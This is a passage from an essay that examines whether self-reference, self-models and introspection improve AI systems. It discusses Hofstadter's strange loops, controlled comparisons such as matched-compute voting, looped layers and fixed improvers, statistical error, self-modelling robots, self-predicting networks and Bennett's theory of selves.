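Another of Aaronson's commenters objects that Hofstadter used self-reference to explain consciousness, not intelligence. This is consistent with Hofstadter's recent statements. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that the strange loop explains what "I" and consciousness are. Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, reproduces a letter in which Hofstadter complains of dozens of emails from people excited about their conversations with language models, all of whom, he says, treat recursion as "some kind of holy grail". He writes that the concept is relevant to consciousness and the "I", but not in the sense they use.

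Hofstadter's 1979 book placed strange loops at the core of intelligence. It also predicted that no program devoted exclusively to chess would ever beat everyone, and that programs able to do so would have general intelligence. Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), which a commenter quotes in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, recounts that the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by looking ahead through enormous numbers of moves, and that Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong". The chess prediction was not about self-reference, but it failed because a simpler method reached the goal, and Aaronson says the strange-loop thesis failed in the same way.

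The objection therefore defends Hofstadter's later theory of the self, but not the thesis many readers took from the earlier book. Aaronson disputes only that thesis and allows that Hofstadter could be right about consciousness.

Aaronson's claim that Hofstadter recognises "true conversational intelligence" in these models is less well supported. Hofstadter says in the interview that they may very soon be far more intelligent than people, but in the letter he finds nothing resembling genuine thinking in the model-written passages his correspondent had sent. The two statements may be compatible, since those passages were all about machine consciousness, but Hofstadter has not simply conceded the point.

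### Mistakes that self-knowledge might prevent

A last reply is that language models are capable, but their remaining errors come from missing self-knowledge. A model that doesn't know the limits of its own knowledge will sometimes confidently state falsehoods. Hofstadter gives examples from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist. He and a colleague asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

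These examples are weak evidence for the reply. A model needs knowledge of bridges to reject the question about the bridge, and self-knowledge would add little. Hofstadter seems to allow for this, since he thinks a future network might recognise absurd questions without being conscious.

Obscure but sensible questions are a better test. If someone asks where a minor nineteenth-century composer was born, the question has an answer, but whether the model should give one or admit ignorance depends on what that particular model has learned. Here a self-model could prevent an error that general knowledge would not. Such a model would be close to what Hofstadter, in the same essay, requires for a strange loop, which is a system thoroughly familiar with its own behaviour, strengths and weaknesses. Developers can also reduce such errors by letting the model search for the answer, so a fair test would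 compare a model that knows when to search with one that always does. If the first were more accurate or cheaper to run, that would show that self-knowledge is useful, and Aaronson could accept this without giving up any of his premises.

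## How can one tell whether self-reference caused a gain?

Adding self-reference to an AI system nearly always adds something else, so a real improvement may have nothing to do with self-reference. For example, a model that reviews its own answer also writes more text, which tends to raise accuracy by itself.

Four common alternative explanations for a gain are extra computation, outside feedback, a wider search, and regularisation, which is pressure towards simpler solutions that carry over better to new cases.

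It is easy to miss outside feedback as the cause of a gain. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions, and the experimenter asks it to try again whenever it is wrong. It can score 100% by switching its answer each time, without reading anything it wrote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that reported gains from self-correction often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Eurisko also had outside help, since Lenat kept removing its bad heuristics. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's judgement that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on this help.

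### A control for each structure

A control is a second system with the same advantages but no self-reference. In the table below, "matched compute" means both systems perform the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). An improver is the program that proposes changes to an agent. It is called fixed if it stays the same throughout the experiment and evolving if it changes, usually because it can edit itself.

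| Structure | What else could explain a gain | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | More computation per token | A plain network at matched compute |
| Self-review | More text, outside feedback | Independent answers and a vote, at the same cost and with the same feedback |
| Self-model | Regularisation from an extra training task | An equally hard prediction task about something else |
| Program that edits its own code | More search | A fixed improver with the same budget |

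Autoregression has no row because ordinary language models produce all their text that way, so an experimenter cannot simply switch it off.

*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) adds looped layers to existing models and compares each looped model with a twin trained on the same data without the loop. If the twin does as well, the loop adds nothing. If the looped model does better, the paper compares it with the best result a plain model can reach with the same FLOPs, for instance by writing longer answers. In the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the loop runs 6 of the 24 layers a second time, so each token takes 30/24 = 1.25 times as much compute.

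This looped model scored 48% on two mathematics tests, and its unlooped twin scored 44%. But small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and the looped model finished more of its answers. A rule that cuts the reasoning short so that the model always writes an answer raised the unlooped twin to 54% without extra compute. When both models used the rule, the looped one scored 57.3% and the unlooped one 54.8% at matched compute. The loop did help this model, but an experimenter who applied the rule to only one of them would have badly misjudged how much.

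Self-models need a different kind of control. Training a network to predict its own internal states gives it an extra task, and extra tasks can improve learning regardless of their content. A control network could instead predict the states of another network of the same size, trained from different random starting weights. If both versions improve equally, the benefit comes from having an extra task. The two tasks should be about equally difficult, since a trivial one would have little effect on learning.

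A similar swap can test self-review. If a model corrects answers from another source as well as it corrects its own, it gains nothing from the answers being its own.

For programs that edit their own code, *Hyperagents* (2026) separates the effect of self-editing from that of search. Its agents can rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes. One control keeps the improver at its initial version while the system continues to produce and test new agents. An ablation removes the archive of earlier agents, so that each new agent replaces the last. Using a similar fixed-improver control, *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) reports a score of 1.326 for an evolving improver and 1.207 for a fixed one. Such comparisons should match total spending as well as the number of rounds, because an improver that has rewritten itself may call the language model more often in each round.

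Even very simple search can compete with more elaborate methods. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly modifies its most promising programs, on nine mathematical problems. With the same $20 budget per problem, asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A variant that showed the model some of its earlier working programs, without favouring the best, did at least as well on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these results could easily change. Hints in the prompt also mattered, as ShinkaEvolve reached a known result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert advice but in only one of three without it.

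Simple search doesn't always match more elaborate methods. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of writing programs that manage mobile networks, giving each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after its first attempts. Which method does best can also depend on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the method that ranked worst with one starting point ranked best with forty. A fair comparison therefore needs results at several budgets.

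### Three answers and a vote

Consider a model that is right 60% of the time on two-choice questions. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. The majority is right if all three answers are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.6³ = 0.216
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432
- total: 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%

Now suppose that a review loop, in which the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, uses as much computation as three answers and scores 64%. That is four points better than a single answer, but the vote does slightly better with the same computation and no self-reading. So the comparison shows no gain from self-reading. The loop might still improve individual answers, but it isn't a better use of the computation.

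The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent and that the model has a 60% chance on every question. Separate samples are independent for any one question, but questions differ in difficulty. If the model has a 90% chance on half of them and 30% on the other half, its average is still 60%. The vote then raises accuracy on the easy half to 97.2% and lowers it on the hard half to 21.6%, for an average of 59.4%. A review loop that scores 64% would have shown a gain over that vote. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a vote over three answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on one test and 2.5 on another. The experimenter therefore has to run the vote on the same questions instead of relying on the formula.

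Mirzaei compared several methods with a plain vote that used the same number of tokens, working out the vote's score from 16 answers drawn for each question. One method was debate, in which three copies of a model read one another's solutions and revise their own before voting. On school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 83.3% with a single answer and 86.7% with debate, which used about nine times as many tokens. A plain vote using as many tokens as debate scored 89.0%.

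Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for sums but not for essays. The control for an essay has to be weaker, such as a draft picked at random from several, and self-review may well beat that.

The amount of compute a loop uses matters less when the loop produces no gain. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one round of self-review moved a model's average only from 50.0 to 50.1. A 64-answer vote reached 52.2, but it used much more compute, so these figures don't show that voting is the better method. *CoRefine* (2026) reports something closer to a clear gain. Its method uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising, and on most tests it reportedly equalled or beat a 20-answer vote with between a half and a twelfth of the tokens.

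It also helps to check that the loop ran. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method that makes a model try again only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct and never retried, so its "Reflexion" runs were single answers, which compared well because they used little compute. In the main experiment of *SelfImprove-Bench*, an agent was allowed to edit all its code, but none of the changes it kept affected its improver.

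### Constant gains, growing gains and jumps

A gain is constant if it is about the same size at every scale. Scale might mean model size, amount of training data or, for an agent that edits itself, the number of rounds of editing. One controlled comparison can establish a gain at one scale, but showing that the gain is constant requires comparisons at several.

Equal gains in percentage points can represent very different reductions in error. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 54% removes 8% of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 94% removes 40%. Reporting how much more data or computation the control needs to catch up avoids this problem. For looped layers, the equivalent is an estimate of how much a repeated layer helps compared with a new one.

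If a gain grows with scale, the gap or the exchange rate should rise across at least three scales by more than chance would explain. Sukthanker and Cameron measured how many training tokens the plain twin needed for each token given to their looped 0.8-billion-parameter model. The ratio rose from 0.90 after 0.15 billion tokens to 1.10 after 1.5 billion and 1.18 after 5 billion. The loop used 1.16 to 1.25 times as much training compute, depending on how one counts, so by the end the savings in tokens roughly offset the extra compute. But the loop's benefit shrank with model size, from four points at 0.8 billion parameters to nothing detectable at 4 or 9 billion. Anyone claiming that a gain grows with scale should therefore specify whether they mean training tokens or model size.

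A jump is a result well above the existing trend. To show one, researchers need enough earlier results to forecast the next, with a range for ordinary scatter, and the new system must score above that range. The control must stay on the trend at the same scale, since better training data would raise both systems' scores. Researchers also need several later results to distinguish a single step up from continuing acceleration. For a self-editing agent, that means recording the score after every round, with both fixed and evolving improvers.

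Some apparent jumps in ability come from how a test is scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, the share of problems solved rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Accuracy on each step improved smoothly, so researchers should also check a measure that gives partial credit.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

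Suppose the review loop got 64 of 100 questions right and a single answer got 60. Another 100 questions would give somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for this uncertainty, called the standard error. For a score s on n questions it is

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.64 × 0.36/100) = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 55% to 73%. If researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score.

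Comparing the two methods question by question gives a more precise estimate. Suppose both were right on 55 questions and both wrong on 31, while only the loop was right on 9 and only the single answer on 5. The interval for the loop's advantage is then −3 to +11 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different questions would widen it to −9 to +17. Both intervals include zero, so the loop may have no advantage. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the paired interval would be about 1.7 to 6.3 points, which excludes zero.

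Narrow intervals matter just as much for a claim that a loop does not help. Sukthanker and Cameron estimated that their loop at 4 billion parameters would have to add about 2.5 points to be worth using. They measured a difference of zero, give or take 1.1 points, which rules out a 2.5-point gain.

A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this variation from the variation due to which questions are on the test. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the first kind, but only adding questions reduces the second. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Answering each question four times instead of once then halves the variance (the square of the standard error), while unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds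 of the original variance.

Agents' results vary between runs because one early difference can change the steps that follow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and results still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely token. An improvement from 31% to 33% in single runs could therefore be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36.

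If training or self-editing is part of the method, the experimenter has to repeat that too. Testing one trained network many times doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. Sukthanker and Cameron trained their smallest model four times with different random seeds, and the looped version did better every time. If the loop made no difference, that would happen about one time in 16.

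Testing more methods makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Among 36 comparisons between equally good methods, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Mirzaei compared other methods with voting 36 times. None of the comparisons significantly favored the other method, and ten significantly favored voting. Only two of those ten remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons.

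A related problem is that self-editing agents can appear to improve by chance, because they keep whichever version scores best. If 50 versions would all score 40% in the long run, the luckiest will typically score about 51% on a test of 100 questions, an apparent gain of 11 points. Gideoni and colleagues saw something similar when they used search methods to design scaffolds for mathematics questions. The chosen scaffolds lost more than ten points on a new test. Simple voting lost about five, probably because the new test was harder. The researchers recommend retesting the most promising candidates on a larger set before choosing one, and reporting final results on the equivalent of at least 300 questions.

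## Do robots and neural networks work better with a model of themselves?

A robot that can simulate its own body can try out movements in the simulation first, which is quicker than trying them for real and doesn't break anything. But the simulation has to match the body, which can change. If a robot loses part of a leg and keeps planning with its old simulation, it will plan movements for a body it no longer has.

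### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006 the engineer Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University gave a four-legged robot the task of discovering how its own parts fit together. The robot had eight motorised joints and could sense how far its body tilted, but its software started without knowing the arrangement of its limbs. The procedure had four steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt of its body.
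2. A search program looks for self-models that would explain the recording. Each is a small physical simulation of a body with its own arrangement of limbs, and the program keeps 15 of them.
3. The program searches for the movement on which the 15 models disagree most about the resulting tilt. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models to fit all the results so far.
4. After 16 such cycles, the program takes the best model and searches for a way of walking that carries the simulated body forward. The robot then walks that way.

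Disagreement between the models shows which movements will be informative. Suppose half the models attach a certain limb to the body and the other half attach it to the end of another limb. A movement that tilts the body by 5 degrees in one half and 20 degrees in the other will rule out half the models, while a movement that tilts it by 5 degrees in all of them won't distinguish them.

The researchers compared this method with two others that chose all the movements at random. One revised its models after every movement, and the other fitted them only once, at the end. All three methods used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. The researchers ran each one 30 times before the robot lost the lower part of one leg and 30 times after. After this damage, the program kept the arrangement of limbs it had already found and re-estimated only their sizes.

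| | Movements chosen for disagreement | Random, models revised each time | Random, models fitted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement | 13 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 7.3 cm | 9.7 cm | 9.6 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 2.2 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.6 cm |

With so few runs, the difference between 13 successes and 7 or 8 could be luck. The differences in average error are much more convincing, at about four standard errors or more. But all three methods built a self-model, so the table shows only that one way of building a self-model is better than two others. It doesn't show that a robot with a self-model does better than one without.

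The evidence on walking comes closer to that question. The researchers used the most successful model from before the damage to plan 30 ways of walking. The real robot showed a clear tendency to move forward when it carried out these plans, but not when it made 30 random sequences of movements. After the damage, a revised model produced a new gait that kept the robot moving.

Random movement is a weak baseline, since a robot without a self-model could still learn by trial and error. Earlier robots had learned to walk and even recovered from damage this way, but they needed hundreds or thousands of physical trials. The robot with a self-model needed 16 movements to learn about its body and no further physical trials to plan a gait. The self-model let it replace slow, risky physical trials with simulated ones.

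### Would an engineer's model do as well?

An accurate model of the robot's body is equally useful for planning whether the robot or an engineer made it. Before the damage, an engineer's model would have been better, because the engineer who built the robot knows the arrangement of its limbs, which the robot found in fewer than half its runs. After the damage, an engineer could measure the broken leg and change one number in the simulation. The robot's own model is therefore most valuable when nobody is there to do this, for example on another planet.

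The 2006 method also needed a simulator with the laws of mechanics already built in, as Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, a later paper with Lipson. They instead trained a self-model entirely on recordings of a robot moving at random. The model predicts the robot's next state from the current state and a motor command.

They then compared two ways of using the same recordings for six simulated robots. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. The other trained the self-model first and let the reinforcement learner practise inside it. The robots had different numbers of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of joints that can move independently. With 1,000 recorded states, the self-model's advantage grew with the number of degrees of freedom, and a straight line accounted for 90%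 of the variation (R² = 0.90).

This suggests that self-models matter more for more complicated bodies, but it is based on only six bodies. If each counts as one data point, the usual 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.36 to 0.99. The bodies also differ in ways besides complexity, such as how easily they fall over.

On a real four-legged robot with 12 motors, training with a self-model increased the distance travelled by 3,000%. That figure sounds more impressive than it is, because the robot trained without a self-model never managed to walk forward, and almost any success is a huge percentage improvement on a distance close to zero. The result still matters because only the robot with a self-model learned to walk, though both were trained on the same amount of data.

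The comparison gave both learners the same data but not the same amount of computation. A learner inside a self-model can practise for as many steps as the researchers like, while the direct learner has only the recorded steps. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a self-model from that of a model of the world. These robots had little around them except a floor, so a model that predicted the robot's movements predicted nearly everything that happened. To show that modelling the *self* matters, researchers would need a setting with other moving objects, where they could compare a model of the robot with an equally accurate model of its surroundings.

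Kwiatkowski and colleagues show one benefit of keeping knowledge of the body separate from knowledge of a task. They used a self-model to teach a simulated robot to walk and then, without collecting new data, to jump. An engineer's simulator can be reused in the same way. Here, such a simulator generated the data, and gaits learned in the self-model were very similar to gaits learned in the simulator, so the self-model had learned a good approximation of what the engineers already knew.

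Lipson's group has since worked on visual self-models. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) reports that this research shows robots can acquire models of their bodies without a hand-written description of how the parts move. That makes self-models easier to obtain, which is an important practical gain if engineers' models are hard to build or soon out of date.

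### Networks that predict their own activations

A neural network has no body to model, but it does have activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a particular input. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. Training minimised a combined error, or loss:

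L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) × [(â₁ − a₁)² + … + (âₙ − aₙ)²].

Here L_c is the classification error, a₁ to aₙ are the actual activations, and â₁ to âₙ are the network's predictions of them. The weights w_c and w_s set the relative importance of the two tasks.

The predictions and the activations both depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the second part of the loss either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues proposed that networks would do the latter and become simpler as a result.

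They tested this on three standard tasks, training each version of each network ten times:

| Task | Network | Values of w_s | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Two layers, with 64 to 512 hidden units | 1 to 50 | Very small, except that the two smallest networks broke down at 20 and 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten categories) | ResNet18, a standard image network, with an added hidden layer | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
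| IMDB (favourable and unfavourable film reviews) | A word-embedding layer and 128 hidden units | 100 and 500 | Slight improvement, mainly at 500 |

They removed the outputs that made the self-predictions, then measured complexity in two ways. The simpler measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. If many weights are close to zero, some inputs have little effect on the layer's output, so the network effectively uses fewer parameters.

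The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), estimates how many parameters matter near the trained solution. It is based on the set of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the set is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect. Within any fixed range of w₂, the set is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.

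Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for most networks of practical interest, so the researchers estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones. They chose the sampling settings partly by looking at the resulting loss curves, so the exact values are uncertain. Comparisons between networks on the same task should be more reliable because those networks shared settings.

Self-prediction reduced both measures on all three tasks. Except in the networks that had broken down, the RLCT fell further as w_s increased. Premakumar and colleagues interpret this as self-regularisation, meaning that a network becomes simpler by learning to predict itself.

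Engineers usually use regularisation to improve accuracy on new examples, but accuracy hardly improved here. Accuracy on the digits was already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the lack of a gain on CIFAR-10. The researchers say they did not predict higher accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that self-prediction changes a network, but only weak evidence that it makes one more capable.

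### Self-prediction or smaller activations?

In the digit and review networks, the layer that had to predict the hidden activations also received them as input. It could have made perfect predictions by copying them. If a is the list of activations and the prediction is Wa, where W is a table of weights, then the error is the squared length of

Wa − a = (W − I)a,

where I is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. According to *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post by the research team, W moved towards I during training but did not reach it.

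As long as W differs from I, the network can also reduce the error by shrinking its activations. Suppose the only hidden unit has an activation of 2, and the layer predicts 0.7 times its input. The prediction is 1.4, and the squared error is 0.36. Raising the factor to 0.85 gives a prediction of 1.7 and reduces the squared error to 0.09. Halving the activation to 1 reduces the squared error by the same amount, even though the factor is still 0.7.

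One reader of the post described an extreme version of this, in which a network always predicts that its activations will be zero and learns to make them very small. Such a network would have no meaningful self-model. Its training would amount to activation regularisation, an existing technique that penalises large activations directly. The reader asked whether that technique would reduce complexity as much, and the team replied that it would compare the two.

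The team argues that self-prediction differs from weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero in the same way whatever the data. The effect of self-prediction depends on how the activations vary together. This is a real difference, but activation regularisation also depends on the data, so the reader's question remains open. Smaller activations don't obviously explain all the results, since a network with smaller activations needs larger final weights to classify with the same confidence, and the final weights became smaller. But smaller activations also slow the growth of those weights during training.

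The paper includes no control in which the network predicts another network's activations. That control would test the researchers' explanation directly, because a network can make its own activations easier to predict but cannot simplify another network's.

Another reader suspected that the networks had more capacity than they needed and that self-prediction just used up the surplus. The two smallest networks broke down when self-prediction had a high weight, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the effect might disappear on problems that use a network's full capacity, or self-prediction might start to reduce accuracy. The same reader noticed that the paper doesn't report how accurate the self-predictions were, so it is hard to know how good a self-model any of these networks had.

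The team also hopes that networks trained this way will be easier for other agents to predict, and therefore better at cooperating. This is plausible if the networks' activations do become simpler, but the experiments involved only single networks classifying images and text.

### Agents with a model of their own attention

The idea about cooperation comes from research on attention. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University and one of Premakumar's co-authors, theorizes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. This schema resembles the brain's model of the body, which tracks where the limbs are without representing every muscle. In an artificial agent, attention selects part of the input for further processing. An attention schema would represent what the agent is attending to and predict how that will change.

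Premakumar and colleagues summarise four earlier studies of agents with an attention schema, without giving figures. Three, including one by Graziano and a colleague, found that the schema can help an agent control its attention. The fourth, by another group, found that it helped modestly when an agent worked alone and a lot when several agents had to cooperate. Premakumar and colleagues add that the reason for these improvements is unknown.

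An ablation can easily make a schema look more useful than it is. If researchers switch off the schema in an agent that has learned to depend on it, performance will probably collapse, even though the agent might have learned to manage without one. It is fairer to compare the agent with a second one that has the same number of parameters but is trained from the start without a schema.

Even if the agent with a schema outperformed that second agent, the gain might have little to do with having a model. An agent that steers its attention needs information about where its attention is pointing, just as a thermostat needs a temperature reading. A third agent could receive this information directly, without predicting what will happen next. If it performed as well as the agent with a schema, ordinary feedback would be enough to produce the gain.

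Agents that cooperate may benefit from predicting what their partners are attending to. Psychologists have found that people use overlapping brain systems to model their own attention and other people's. If the same is true of artificial agents, an attention schema might help mainly by making partners easier to understand. Researchers could test this by comparing agents given a model of their own attention with agents given a model of their partners' attention.

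### Networks that experiment on themselves

Tomaszewski's experiments concern predicting what would happen if part of a network stopped working, rather than predicting its current activations. In a method called Self-Interventional Learning, a system switches off some of its own components, measures the effect, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried.

The main experiments use a small artificial system with 24 components, whose output is a probability. If p₀ is the normal output and p is the output after a change, the cost of the change is

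C = average of (p₀ − p)² ÷ variance of p₀.

A cost of 0 means that the change makes no difference. For two components i and j, the interaction is

J(i, j) = C(i and j off) − C(i off) − C(j off).

Suppose two components are redundant, meaning that each can do the same job. Switching off either one might reduce performance by 0.01, while switching off both reduces it by 0.30, so J = 0.28. If two components work only as a pair, switching off either might reduce performance by 0.20, and switching off both would also reduce it by 0.20, so J = −0.20. Tomaszewski built three pairs of each kind into the system, along with components that were critical, replaceable or of little importance. The learner had to discover these pairs and roles from its experiments.

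In one experiment, the system switched off each component separately and then between 4 and 56 of the 276 possible pairs. Its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 after 4 pairs to 0.015 after 56. In a separate test, it correctly identified the direction of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only about 18% of pairs whose components work only together.

Choosing pairs at random worked at least as well as using Tomaszewski's rule, which was meant to find informative pairs and fixed their order in advance. Lipson's robot did benefit from choosing its own experiments, but it chose them by looking for disagreement among its current models, which it updated after every movement.

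As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the data so that each pair was matched with another pair's result, and the error rose from 0.014 to 0.074. So the predictions depended on correct information about this particular system, though almost any learner would do badly with shuffled data.

A harder test measured whether the self-model improved decisions. The system repeatedly had to choose which of six pairs of components to switch off, with as little damage as possible. Tomaszewski scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best of the six pairs and 1 for the worst, and compared the system with a simple rule that added the damage from switching off each component separately.

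| Type of decision | Regret with the learned self-model | Regret with the adding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs matter | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Pairs that work only together matter | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All decisions | 0.261 | 0.286 |

Random choices had an average regret of 0.383, so the learned model and the adding rule both did better than chance. The overall difference between them was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.075 to +0.030). That difference also depends on the equal mix of decisions, since the learned model would do much worse than the adding rule if most pairs were ordinary. The adding rule is also a simple self-model, because it relies on 24 measurements of this system. Self-knowledge therefore helped in this experiment, but the more elaborate form was better only where components were redundant.

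This may also be a self-model only in a loose sense, because the predictions came from a standard regression program separate from the 24 components. An engineer who ran the same program on the same measurements would have made the same predictions. If we count the program and the components as a single system, that system has a self-model by the definition used here, but the benefit again comes from having accurate information about the system, regardless of who gathers it.

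Tomaszewski also tested a related method on image classifiers, which had to add backup copies of some of their units before they were damaged. A learned self-model chose which units to copy, including many it had never tried copying. The comparison method had the same budget and chose the best of the copies it had tried. On pictures of clothing, the damaged networks were 0.55 percentage points more accurate with the self-model than with the comparison method, and the self-model did better in 31 of 35 runs. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, the advantage over 82 runs was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.31 to +0.37.

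The self-model's predictions on CIFAR-10 were fairly accurate, with a correlation of about 0.69 between predicted and actual benefits, but they gave the network no advantage over direct testing. Dropout, a common technique that switches off units at random during training, did much better than either. It left damaged networks 4.4 points more accurate than the self-model did, by making them less dependent on any one unit.

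### Does any ability require a self-model?

The experiments so far concern whether self-models help. Bennett (2026) argues that some abilities are impossible without them in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He is mainly interested in consciousness, but his theorems are about what an agent can do. He describes three levels of self, each with an ability that he says depends on it.

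A first-order self distinguishes what an agent causes from what it only observes. Suppose a robot sees a door open. It has learned how to open doors if it pushed the door, but perhaps not if someone else did. Under Bennett's theorem, an agent's internal state must record which case occurred if the agent would do better by treating the two differently and they look the same in every other respect. This is hard to dispute, because an agent can't respond to a difference that leaves no trace inside it. But the trace can be as small as a single bit that the motor software sets whenever it sends a command.

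A second-order self represents how a listener interprets the agent. Bennett proves its value with a game in which a speaker must communicate a secret bit, 0 or 1. Half of all listeners take the signal literally and half reverse it, and the speaker doesn't know which kind it faces. Any fixed way of signalling succeeds half the time. If the speaker can first send a test 0 and see how the listener reads it, the speaker can succeed every time by reversing the real message when the listener reads 1.

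The proof shows that the speaker must use the listener's response. Bennett calls the resulting knowledge a second-order self because the speaker represents how the listener represents the speaker. One could equally call it knowledge about the listener. A two-line program that stores the response and reverses the message when necessary would play the game perfectly, and few people would say it had a self.

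A third-order self can restrict its own future behaviour. In Bennett's game, another player must decide whether to trust an agent that would profit from exploiting that trust. If the agent can't commit itself, the other player foresees the exploitation and refuses. If the agent can accept a small loss to remove its option to exploit, trusting it becomes rational. The mathematics shows that removing the option is valuable, but not that the agent has to represent its future self. Someone else could impose the restriction, for example by holding a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats.

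Bennett also ran a simulation for each level. The one for the first-order self compared two ways of choosing among rules that fit the same observations. One picked the shortest rule, and the other picked the "weakest", the one compatible with the largest number of further possibilities. They made different choices on about 31% of tasks. When all further possibilities were equally likely, the weakest rule was always the best choice, while choosing the shortest reduced the odds of success by an average of 13 bits, or a factor of about 8,000. This result concerns how to generalise from examples, and it can't show what a self-model contributes because the two methods don't differ in whether they have one.

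The simulation of communication uses more symbols and more kinds of listener. A speaker that assumed the wrong kind of listener succeeded 18.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A speaker with two well-chosen test signals succeeded 92.6% of the time, and one with two random test signals succeeded 84.5% of the time. But the test signals gave these speakers outside feedback that the first speaker never received. They used it to rule out possible listeners, which required no other knowledge of themselves.

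In the simulation of trust, neither silence nor promises that required no sacrifice produced any trust. Binding moves produced trust in 44% of the randomly generated games when the players interacted once, and in 95% when they interacted five times, because the benefits of cooperation grew while the agent had to make the binding sacrifice only once. When Bennett assumed that some agents are honest by nature, promises alone produced trust in 63% of the single-interaction games. Bennett calculated these figures from what rational players would do, without building agents with and without selves to compare.

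Bennett describes the simulations as deliberately minimal demonstrations, not tests of intelligence. They show that certain information and moves are valuable in games designed to require them. Showing that a self-model is necessary in a richer sense would require a task on which agents without one keep failing, even with the same feedback and options as agents that have one. Finding such a task would not contradict Aaronson's argument, since the self-model could emerge in ordinary training.

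## Does the self-knowledge of language models help them?

If a language model developed a self-model during ordinary training, it should be able to report facts about itself that it could not have learned from text about language models in general. A report, even a correct one, counts as introspection only if it depends on the model's own internal states, since a model can happen to be right by repeating what people have written about language models. Even introspection might do nothing except produce reports, so whether it improves the model's work is a separate question.

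### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. One question asks what the second character of the model's reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers check the prediction by running the original prompt separately.

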